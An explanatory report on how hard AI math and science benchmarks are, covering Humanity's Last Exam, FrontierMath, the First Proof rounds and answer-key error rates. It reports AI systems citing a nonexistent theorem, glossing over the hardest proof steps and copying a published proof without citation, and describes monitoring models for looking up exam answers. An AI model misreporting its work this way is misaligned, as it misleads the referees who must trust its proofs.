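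A first-hand account by cesaregardito, in *Humanity's last exam*, supports part of this. The contributor tried to stump the models with group theory for good undergraduates, and then with material from a master's course. The first three models failed most of the harder questions, but OpenAI's o1 solved them at the first attempt. The models first had real trouble with questions about calculations using the more obscure theorems of modular representation theory, the small branch of algebra in which the contributor did a doctorate. Even then, they got many right, especially o1. Two of the contributor's questions made it into the exam.

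The contributor did not think those questions were necessarily harder. They said some of the master's material was definitely more difficult, but also more common. No question on Galois theory, a standard subject in algebra, passed the model-failure filter. The contributor suspected that the models' training data included a great deal of Galois theory and very little about the contributor's specialty. The filter thus pushed at least one author who wanted to write good questions from hard, popular topics towards easier, rarer ones.

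In the same account, the contributor also replied to the argument about prizes, saying they thought that these organisers, unlike others, wanted the best questions rather than the most. The contributor called the result a solid benchmark because DeepSeek-R1, which came out after the questions had been collected, solved fewer than 10 per cent of them. If the questions had only exploited quirks of the five models used to filter them, a new model should have done better. It is also not obvious that an exam for experts should avoid specialised knowledge. Looking up a definition in modular representation theory takes a minute, but understanding it well enough to calculate with it usually takes months.

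Later scores make it hard to accept that Humanity's Last Exam was simply easy. GPT-4o solved 2.7 per cent of it, o1 solved 8.0 per cent, and GPT-5 solved 25.3 per cent in 2025. In 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 reached 65.0 per cent with tools, according to the software company Vellum. By September of that year, other models had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Humanity's Last Exam has remained unsolved for longer, although errors in its answer keys may account for some of that.

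### What tools add

Developers often report two scores on the exam, one without tools and one where the model can search the web and run programs. This makes a rough open-book test. The scores below come from R&D World and Vellum, and the last column is the share of missed points that the tools recovered, calculated with the formula above. All figures are in per cent.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Share recovered |
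|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 18 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 10 |

Tools recovered 10 to 18 per cent of the missing points on the exam, compared with about 90 per cent when Chen and colleagues supplied the BrowseComp documents. If most of the exam's difficulty came from facts anyone could find online, strong search systems should have gained far more. The exam therefore seems much less obscure than BrowseComp, and the jargon argument looks weaker.

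The comparison is loose, though. The true open-book gain could be larger, because a model that searches may fail to find the source, or smaller, because some of the gain must come from running programs rather than reading. The strongest models have probably memorised many of the sources, which would raise their "no tools" scores on obscure questions and may be why tools helped the last two models least. The questions that models still miss with tools could be hard, have wrong answer keys, or depend on facts that are in no online source.

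People now discuss the exam's questions online, so a model that can search the web may find the answers there. hugobowne's *Humanity's Last Exam* summarises how Anthropic dealt with this when it tested Mythos Preview. Anthropic blocked known pages about the exam, had another model read the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. Without such measures, any question would eventually become easy to look up, even one that needs a lot of reasoning.

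Independent scores are a little lower than the developers' own. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5 per cent on the 2,158 questions that don't need a picture, without tools. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main index now uses HLE-Diamond, a version of the exam with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. That split would allow a better test than the one above, because web search should raise scores much more on the knowledge half if the labels are right.

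### Ten problems that were already solved

In October 2025, OpenAI staff saw a successful search and mistook it for a mathematical breakthrough. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who later selected the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős left behind. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that he started it in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten.

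At first, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted only that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems.

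Bloom called that "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Futurism's *Do the Math*. The Decoder explains that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, quotes Bubeck's later explanation that GPT-5 could help researchers search through existing results, and that the point had never been new ones.

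GPT-5 gave the papers along with the solutions, so everyone could see that it had found the answers in the literature. If the ten problems had been in a benchmark with answers such as "true" or "false", a model that found an old paper would have received the same credit as one that proved the result. To rule this out, an author has to search the literature at least as well as the model does. Bloom had spent more than two years on his list and had still missed the published solutions to these ten problems.

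The search was still hard because the papers were scattered and mathematicians often use different terms for the same idea, so searching for a problem's wording may not find its solution. Terence Tao thought such literature searches were where AI would help mathematicians most in the near term. Adamczewski and Bloom could choose problems for FrontierMath Erdős from the 652 that Bloom's site still listed as open in August 2026, and they require a proof that a computer can check. A model that finds a forgotten paper still has to turn the paper's argument into such a proof, though that is likely to be much easier than discovering the argument.

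### Persistence

Obscure questions measure how long and how well a solver searches, which is useful to know when choosing a research assistant. Chen and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-20B at different levels of effort. At low effort, it made about two searches per question and got 13.4 per cent right. At high effort, it made about 24 searches and got 34.6 per cent right. Qwen3-32B could read the documents well when the researchers supplied them, but it averaged less than one search per question, even though the instructions told it to search.

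However, the score also depends partly on the search engine. GPT-4.1's score on the same questions more than doubled when the researchers replaced keyword search with search by meaning.

This is also why obscurity soon stops making a question hard. A program can go through all 2,000 novels, whereas a person would tire after the first hundred, and companies can improve the result by buying better search or running more agents. To stay obscure, a fact would have to be somewhere no search engine reaches, such as a parish ledger whose only copy is in an archive. No AI system could answer a question about an entry in that ledger, and the author could prove the answer with a photograph. But the question would only test whether someone had been to the archive, and it would stop working once somebody scanned the ledger.

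## Do unpublished results make questions that machines cannot answer?

An unpublished research result is a better basis for a test question than an entry in a parish ledger. Search engines can't find it because its author has never put it online, but a good enough solver can still work it out. Researchers produce such results all the time. Most are small steps toward something bigger, and they may sit in a notebook for a year or more before a paper appears.

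The author solved the question, so it can't be beyond the author's ability. The author's advantages over someone starting from scratch are more time and access to an unpublished result. A lemma may have taken its author three weeks of false starts, while a test gives AI systems one day to prove it.

FrontierMath's problems are also new, but a program grades only a short final answer. First Proof, a series of tests that research mathematicians started in 2026, requires complete proofs, and specialists have refereed every submission since the second round. The three rounds so far have had ten problems each, and the maximum proof length has increased each round.

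### Ten lemmas in February

For the first round, eleven mathematicians picked ten questions that had come up in their research and that they had since solved. The answers had never appeared online, in a talk or anywhere else in public. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that they chose such questions because AI systems had become so good at searching the literature that an ordinary test could hardly separate solving a problem from finding its solution. Participants could then let their systems search the web as much as they liked.

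The proofs were about five pages or less. That limit reflected what AI systems could handle at the time, so most of the questions were lemmas, intermediate results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. Many were too minor to publish on their own. One question was whether every network contains a fairly large set of points that are only weakly linked to each other, in a precise sense defined with matrices. The mathematicians posted their answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

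Beforehand, they had tried about 20 questions on the best public models, partly to find the models' limits. They kept a question only if the model found no existing answer that the question's author had missed. The models had one attempt at each question and struggled with many of them. By the organisers' count, they solved two of the final ten. OpenAI did better with an unreleased model, run with limited human supervision. The company first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably right, but withdrew one after outside mathematicians examined it, leaving five.

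Both numbers are uncertain because the organisers had set no grading scheme and could not see how much help a system had received. Some outside submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations with mathematicians, although the rules excluded human mathematical input.

### Thirty referees in June

In the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Mathematicians sent in problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. They wrote down in advance what was new in the argument and how hard they thought the problem was, and one outside expert refereed each human proof. The mathematicians also agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system, except in a controlled test where the companies would keep no data.

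That test took place in late April. The contributors gave their problems to versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems on the final list, so the test in effect selected problems that the models failed. It also eliminated two candidates. For one, a model immediately reduced the problem to a result in the literature. For the other, a model's search found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the author asked to withdraw the problem. Both authors had kept their proofs private but apparently didn't know that most of the answer was already public. Gilbert writes in *First Proof, Second Proof*, a behind-the-scenes account of the round, that there were about 20 questions in the early stages.

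Four systems took the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, check and revise its work. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich, used GPT-5.5 Pro with three other models. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) also used GPT-5.5 Pro, and Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. Errors on OpenAI's side left ProofCouncil without a submission for Problem 6, so the four systems produced 39 proofs in total.

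About 30 specialists graded the proofs, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three of them read each proof, and they knew the systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. They graded each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected, and the first two grades counted as a pass. A flaw was minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

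ProofCouncil passed six problems, GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness five each, and Momus one. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Of the other three, Problems 8 and 10 had some solutions that needed major revisions, and every solution to Problem 4 was rejected.

The problems that passed the April filter therefore did not stay hard for long. About a month after the ordinary models had failed on all ten, GPT-5.5 Pro solved half of them with a single prompt each, for a total of $117. The organisers could not include it in the April test because OpenAI did not offer it on terms that kept the questions private.

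Nature reported that the systems had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. But no mathematician took the test, and it is hard to believe anyone could have solved six of its ten problems in a day, since each came from a different specialism. The natural comparison is with the authors, who had each solved only one of the ten, without a deadline.

### What the authors expected

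Authors wrote down their estimates of difficulty before the test, so these can be compared with the results. The last column shows how many of the submitted proofs passed.

| Problem | Authors' estimate of difficulty | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days, but not weeks | 3 of 4 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Fairly quick with the author's earlier proof, perhaps years without it | 3 of 4 |
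| 3. Discrete probability | Needs a nice idea and wide knowledge; a full answer would be very hard | 1 of 4 |
| 4. Metric geometry | About two weeks at a third of the author's working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5. Random processes | Four to five weeks for a group with the right mix of skills | 1 of 4 |
| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months of serious effort by two people | 2 of 3 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Three or four hours | 4 of 4 |
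| 8. Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Not too long once one knows a certain trick | 3 of 4 |
| 10. Operator algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

The estimates matched the systems' results on the easiest problem but otherwise matched them poorly. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors needed only a few hours for Problem 7, and spent most of that time trying to prove something false before they looked for a counterexample. All four systems found a counterexample too. Problem 6 had taken months, but both GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness gave essentially flawless proofs. Problem 4 had taken Larry Guth of MIT perhaps three or four full working days, and none of the systems solved it.

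The hours are a crude measure because they depend on what the author was doing at the time. The months on Problem 6 were spent on a larger conjecture that the problem comes from, so the problem itself may have taken much less time. Guth proved his proposition as a postdoctoral researcher and was presumably recalling the effort years later.

Only Problem 8 came with an estimate of an AI system's chances. The estimate gave a sufficiently advanced system a 60 to 70 per cent chance of finding the right construction and a 40 to 50 per cent chance of proving clearly that it works. None of the four systems passed, but three of them relied on the same model, so the results are weaker evidence against the estimate than four independent failures would be.

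*最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Lauren Williams, one of the round's organisers, as saying that the problems the systems failed to solve were not necessarily harder. She thought their topics and proof ideas were simply further from published work. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said the systems failed on some problems because they did not find the one clever idea used in the human proof, and on others because they had the right overall plan but could not fill in all the details.

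Pooled knowledge can help an author less than it might seem to, as with Problem 5, which asks whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Jonathan Mattingly said that some members of his group had the idea for the main argument, while others knew how to prove the technical estimates it needed. ProofCouncil had both kinds of knowledge. It proved the result by a different route, which impressed the referees and gave a slightly stronger intermediate result than the human proof.

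### A Möbius band made of triangles

Problem 2 shows how a private answer can depend on a public method. A Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half twist and joined at the ends. If a strip one unit wide is too short, it can't make the turn without passing through itself. Mathematicians knew that any length above √3, or about 1.73 units, was enough. In 2025 Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof that nothing shorter works. The conjecture had been open for almost 50 years, and he had worked on it on and off for about four.

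For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a band of flat triangles. When the strip is bent into shape, each triangle's edge along the border gets shorter and its other two edges get longer. The limit is still √3, but the theorem about paper doesn't apply, because paper can't stretch. Schwartz wrote the question so that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand its proofs and adapt them to triangles. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the paper could do this fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years.

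ProofCouncil, GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness all translated the paper, and two of their proofs copied it closely enough to reuse Schwartz's labels B, T, D and H. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness didn't cite the paper, and GPT-5.5 Pro cited it only as background for a different part of the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues say they would have flagged such a submission from a human for plagiarism. Schwartz had promised to be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. The second half of ProofCouncil's proof came closest, building a band from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees.

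By Schwartz's estimate, a source that anyone could read turned a problem that would have taken years into a fairly quick one. The translation still took much more mathematical skill than copying a fact from a web page. Momus tried applying the published theorem directly, but the referees rejected that approach.

### A question with half an answer

Problem 3 came closest to being too hard for its own authors. Suppose some numbers add up to 1, and each is kept with probability p, independently of the others. The problem is to find every p for which the kept numbers total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the numbers are.

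Some values are easy to rule out. Let p be 0.4 and take three numbers, each equal to 1/3. The total reaches 0.4 only if at least two of them survive, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

which is less than 0.4. The same three numbers rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two numbers of 1/2 rule out every p between 1/2 and 1.

Other values of p are easy to confirm if they equal 1/k for some whole number k. If the numbers are dealt at random into k piles, the piles add up to 1, so at least one of them holds 1/k or more. Every pile has the same chance of holding that much, so the first pile does so with probability at least 1/k. Each number lands in the first pile with probability 1/k, so this is the statement the question asks about. Alon and three co-authors had already published an argument for these values.

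That leaves the other values of p below 1/3. The question covered all of them, but Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set it, could prove the statement only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their proof used a connection they noticed to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old statement about sums of numbers that mathematicians have proved only in part. They suspected that proving the statement for the whole range up to 1/3 might be as hard as proving the full conjecture.

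GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both claimed to prove the whole range. Each proof relied on two lemmas that were not in the works it cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. ProofCouncil proved only the cases 1/k and, with an argument that seems to be new, the cases 2/k for k of at least 6. It missed the connection that the authors considered the point of the problem, but it passed with minor revisions.

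Human referees could give credit for a correct partial answer that differed from the authors' own. A grading program would have needed a complete answer key, which nobody had.

### Nine out of ten in October

The third round allowed proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, each of which again had one attempt with no human help. The referees now scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. An incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank page or an openly partial result scored zero.

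| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with four others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that each of the ten problems had been solved by at least one system. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. Every proof from Humanize contained major errors. MerLean could call on GPT-6 Astra but did worse than that model did alone, so wrapping a model in a harness doesn't always help.

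According to First Proof, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's gain is two only if one credits it with the earlier Problem 6, for which it produced no proof because of the technical fault. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, likewise gave the best June score as six or seven. Costs also fell. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36, or about $5 for each correct proof, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888, or about $210 for each.

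*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The 0.5 threshold also accepts proofs with small, easily corrected errors. The improvement still looks real, since the best system solved nearly every problem in the second round, which allowed longer proofs.

Some of the problems that machines failed to solve in June have also been solved since. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a harness called Ansatz on the June problems in September, with web access turned off. It recorded full solutions to nine of them, including Guth's Problem 4, which took 281 million tokens (word fragments). A separate agent, rather than human referees, checked the proofs, and it ran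 on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had written them. The human solutions had also been public for three months, so the result is weaker evidence than the official rounds. Some of the same researchers had built the UCLA entry in June.

Ansatz solved every problem in full except Problem 3. Its researchers spent 322 million tokens on that problem and, like the authors, reached only a partial answer. The missing part was probably the only thing in the June test that a private proof could not have supplied.

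### A few questions a year

Questions of this kind are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in February that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few a year. At three a year, a test as large as Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 public questions, would need a year's work from more than 800 mathematicians. First Proof's rounds have ten questions each, too few to separate systems of similar ability. A system with an 80 per cent chance on every problem would solve nine or ten of them 38 per cent of the time, and seven or fewer 32 per cent of the time. The difference between ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra could therefore be luck, though ProofCouncil also beat its main model in June.

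First Proof can use each set of problems only once, because the organisers publish the questions, the human proofs, the systems' proofs and the referees' reports so that anyone can check the results. After that, a model may have seen the answers. FrontierMath can reuse its problems because Epoch AI keeps most of them private, but outsiders have to trust Epoch's account of them. A fourth First Proof round, with new problems, is due in the first half of January 2027.

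Checking the proofs takes the most work. Jiang and colleagues list 100 referee recommendations for the 39 submissions in the second round, each from an expert who had to read up to twelve pages. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that Abouzaid named the difficulty of checking the solutions as one of the round's main findings. A short answer key would have been little use for some problems. Problem 9, for instance, asked for a way to interpret certain numbers as counts of objects, and the three systems that passed gave three different interpretations, none of which was the authors' own.

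The systems also made errors that only a careful reader would catch. They often proved the routine parts in great detail and then claimed that the hardest step followed from standard arguments. In its answer to Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it was supposed to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such theorem. Guth would have noticed at once, but a referee from a neighbouring field who trusted the citation might have accepted the proof. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10 had the right approach and cost only a few hundred dollars to generate, but a referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it. The negative scores in the third round were meant to spare referees some of this work.

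Mathematicians can collect research questions faster if they accept results already in print. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) presents 100 research-level questions with known answers that 49 mathematicians assembled in about six weeks, mostly during a three-day workshop. Five leading models tried each question once, and 41 questions remained unsolved. The organisers then ran three of the models 20 times each, which left 16 unsolved. They also ran two slower models with longer reasoning three times each, which left two. Most of the 41 questions needed only more attempts or more computing.

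### The same idea in physics

Physicists have also built a benchmark from their own unpublished research. CritPt appeared in 2025, and more than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges, each of which is designed to resemble a small research project for someone new to the field. They also divided the challenges into 190 smaller tasks, so that a model could get credit for part of a project. The answers are short, hard to guess and easy for a program to check. This avoids the refereeing that First Proof needs, but it also means that a model can pass without sound reasoning.

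When CritPt came out, the best model, GPT-5, solved less than 6 per cent of the full challenges, and about 10 per cent when it could write and run programs. Later models have done better. As FrontierMath showed, a low starting score is a poor guide to how long a benchmark will stay hard.

### Secret and easy

Keeping a result private stops a solver from looking it up, but it doesn't make the result any harder to derive. In June, Sarkar's Problem 7 and Guth's Problem 4 were equally secret, yet all four systems solved the first and none solved the second. If Sarkar had published his counterexample a month earlier, the systems might have looked it up, but they were evidently able to construct it themselves.

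If Williams is right about distance from the literature, an author with many unpublished results should choose the one least like anything in print. Authors are not well placed to judge that. The two who lost their problems in April had presumably thought they were new until a language model's search showed otherwise. An author's best option is to run the same kind of search first, with a strong model and more than 30 minutes, and accept that the next model may find a paper this one missed.

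## How often is the answer key wrong?

A question writer can search the literature, keep a result private and still record the wrong answer. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n) for which m² + n² is a multiple of mn − 1. The answer key lists four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3).

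But 9 and 2 also work, because 9² + 2² = 85, 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, and 85 is 5 × 17. The question closely resembles Problem 6 from the 1988 olympiad, and the same trick produces more pairs. The quotient is always 5, so whenever m and n work, 5m − n and m work too. Starting from 2 and 1, this gives 9 and 2, then 43 and 9, and so on forever. The key lists only the smallest pair in each chain. Whoever wrote it probably worked down to those pairs, as in the proof of Problem 6, and forgot that they generate larger ones.

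GPT-5 gave the complete answer. The grading program, another language model, marked it wrong because it had instructions to treat the key as correct. An older grading program accepted the answer, but that program was wrong in nearly all the other cases where the two programs gave different grades.

### Why nobody notices

When a school quiz has a wrong answer key, many students notice and complain. Errors are harder to catch in a question near the limit of its author's ability. The author reached the answer once, with effort, and may have little idea whether a different number would have looked just as plausible. Perhaps a dozen other people could work it out, and each would need days.

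Reviewers therefore usually read the author's solution instead of solving the problem themselves. This is much quicker, but a solution with one bad step can look convincing to someone who didn't have to work it out. Ballon and colleagues saw this happen with a set of 4,428 problems. A mathematician with a doctorate read every problem twice, checking that it could be solved and graded. The researchers then looked closely at 100 of GPT-5's answers on which the two grading programs disagreed, and found that the problem itself was at fault in 14 cases. Eleven had a wrong or incomplete key, and three had an ambiguity that became clear only when somebody tried to solve them. The 14 per cent is not an error rate for the whole set, since one would expect more errors among disputed answers.

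Test writers also can't spot the mistake from the scores. If they want a hard test, they recheck a question that every model gets right, since it is too easy, but they have less reason to recheck one that every model gets wrong, since that is the result they wanted.

### Second opinions on GPQA

GPQA, a graduate-level science test, checked its answer key by having two other specialists in the same field try each question. Across the whole collection, they matched the question writer's answer only 65 per cent of the time, so up to 35 per cent of the questions might have been faulty.

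The makers then read through the disagreements. In a quarter of them, the specialist explained their own mistake, and counting these cases as agreement raises the rate to 74 per cent. The other 26 per cent is an upper limit on how often the answer key is wrong, because an expert can be wrong without realising it. The main test set includes only questions where both specialists agreed with the question's writer, or where one agreed and the other had made a clear mistake.

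This took roughly two hours of expert time per question and cost about $120,000 in all. Mistakes still got through, though a good solver can sometimes find the intended answer anyway. In one question about quantum computing, the option marked correct contained a wrong formula, but a physicist who spotted the error could still tell which option the author meant.

### Forty-two per cent

FrontierMath's problems are much harder to check than GPQA's. Mathematicians reviewed each one before Epoch AI accepted it, and Epoch estimated early on that about 1 in 20 had an error. According to systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found two with wrong answers, six with missing assumptions and two whose answers a solver could guess. Epoch seems to have counted only the wrong answers in its early estimate.

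In October 2025 Epoch AI said that it had estimated an error rate of 7 per cent when it released FrontierMath. By October its staff knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of the problems, but assumed a rate of 10 per cent to be safe. They then used AI systems to help check the whole set. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by 11 May 2026, and Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid. After a thorough human review, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark on 12 June.

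| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42 |

Epoch could repair nearly all the faulty problems in the lower tiers but had to drop 7 of the 19 faulty ones in Tier 4. Research-level problems are presumably harder to repair because a flaw in the answer key may mean the author's result was wrong.

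Epoch published these totals without a breakdown by kind of error. Its October article had listed three kinds: fatal ambiguities in the question, mistakes in the key, and faults in the program that compares a response with the key. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, calls the errors "small but critical", and a missing assumption, for example, can be both. If the question about m and n leaves out the word "positive", then 0 and 7 also qualify, because 0 × 7 − 1 is −1 and 49 is a multiple of −1. Most solvers would assume the numbers are positive, but one who didn't would correctly give a different answer.

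Bad luck in sampling can't explain the low early estimates. If the second reviewers could have detected errors in 42 per cent of the problems, they would have had about a two-in-a-million chance of finding two or fewer in a sample of 35. Either they missed most of the errors or they counted errors differently. Counting problems with missing assumptions as well as those with wrong answers gives up to eight in 35, or 23 per cent, much closer to the audit's figure.

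The reviewers may also have been checking the wrong thing. An assumption that seems obvious to the author probably seems obvious to a colleague from the same field, and a reader who checks the argument line by line may not check the code that produced the final number. Since nearly all the problems are private, outsiders couldn't report mistakes. When the best model solved only 29 per cent of the problems in a single run, Epoch had little reason to investigate each answer that differed from the key, but it had more reason to do so as the models improved.

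Scores from before and after June are hard to compare. Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 on the new version with roughly 88 per cent, about ten points ahead of the next model. That lead is about four of the 41 private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38 per cent on the old version, but Fable 5 was a newer model, so the gap reflects both better answer keys and a better model.

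### Two audits of one exam

Humanity's Last Exam is public, so outsiders could check it. The organisers paid people to report errors until March 2025. According to Scale Labs' page on the exam, they then removed the questions that people had correctly flagged, along with any that a web search easily answered. The public set shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500, and the models' scores hardly changed.

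FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, tested its system on the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found some of the answers puzzling. With a team of experts, it compared the answers and their explanations with published research. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a 2025 forum post, quotes FutureHouse's finding that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7 per cent of the answers to text-only questions.

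FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted itself.

The examples suggest that some question writers were trying to trick the models. Metacelsus, commenting on the study in another forum, quotes a question that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, so a chemist who answered radon would get no credit. Oganesson is an artificial element that physicists first made that year, a few atoms at a time. Each atom lasts less than a thousandth of a second, so at practically every moment of 2002 there was none on Earth.

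In another case the answer might be right, but the explanation was based on the false assumption that nobody had ever found a snakefly, a small predatory insect, in New Zealand. The *Encyclopedia of Insects* records that people introduced snakeflies there more than a century ago, though they did not become established.

The organisers responded by running their own check. An update to the forum post gives their result as 18 per cent, or 25 per cent when they counted disagreements in a way closer to FutureHouse's. These figures come from a health-focused part of the exam and measure how often experts disagreed with the key. As GPQA's makers had found, that is not quite the same as how often the key was wrong. Even so, the organisers' and FutureHouse's figures ended up only a few points apart.

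*HLE-Verified* (2026) is an independent revision of the whole exam, published in February. Of the 2,500 public questions, its reviewers confirmed 668 as correct and repaired 1,143, leaving 689 in neither group. Two experts worked separately on each repair, an AI model checked the result for consistency, and another expert made the final decision. The repairs covered unclear wording and faulty explanations as well as wrong answers, so the share of correct keys could be higher than the 27 per cent of questions confirmed. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version.

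The original organisers have since published corrected versions too. They have updated HLE-Rolling with feedback from other researchers, and released a new version of it on 17 September 2026. HLE-Rolling also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve, so a model's score can fall even though the keys are better. Scale Labs says the aim is to have a replacement ready when models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original, the point at which errors in the keys prevent scores from rising. Another version, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on it are not directly comparable with scores on its own older test, which left out the questions with pictures.

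### What the filter leaves behind

Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong. This kind of filter removes easy questions but keeps those with wrong answer keys, so it raises the share of wrong keys even if every author is careful.

Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions and 100 have wrong keys. Models solve half of the 900 sound questions but never give the recorded answer to a question with a wrong key. The filter removes the questions that models solve, leaving 450 sound questions and all 100 faulty ones, so 18 per cent of the remaining questions are faulty. If models instead solve 90 per cent of the sound questions, only 90 of those remain, and the 100 faulty questions outnumber them.

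In general, let e be the share of keys that are wrong and p the share of sound questions that models solve. Then

wrong share among unsolved questions = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p))

These are some values, in per cent:

| Wrong keys at the start | Models solve 50 | Models solve 90 | Models solve 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 34 | 72 |
| 10 | 18 | 53 | 85 |
| 20 | 33 | 71 | 93 |

The same arithmetic applies to an unfiltered benchmark once models have solved most of it. The questions still unsolved are the most likely to have wrong keys, and people also cite them as evidence that the test is still hard.

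Humanity's Last Exam recorded more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions, of which about 13,000 got past the models. If 1 attempt in 20 had a wrong key and all of those got past the models, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27 per cent, would be faulty. This estimate is crude because some attempts may have been versions of the same question. But revision would, if anything, raise the share of faulty questions. An author whose question is too easy changes it until the models fail, and the last change may have broken the question instead of making it harder.

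Human reviewers check the questions that pass the filter, and they must be very accurate to bring the share of faulty questions back to its original level. In the case with 100 faulty questions and 90 sound ones, suppose reviewers catch 80 of the faulty questions and mistakenly reject 9 of the sound ones. Then 20 of the remaining 101 questions are faulty, about twice the rate before the filter.

The formula assumes that models never match a wrong key, but they sometimes do. A model may share a misconception with the question's author, and nearly a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple choice, so a guess can match a wrong key by chance. If models match 30 per cent of the wrong keys, the 53 per cent in the table falls to 44.

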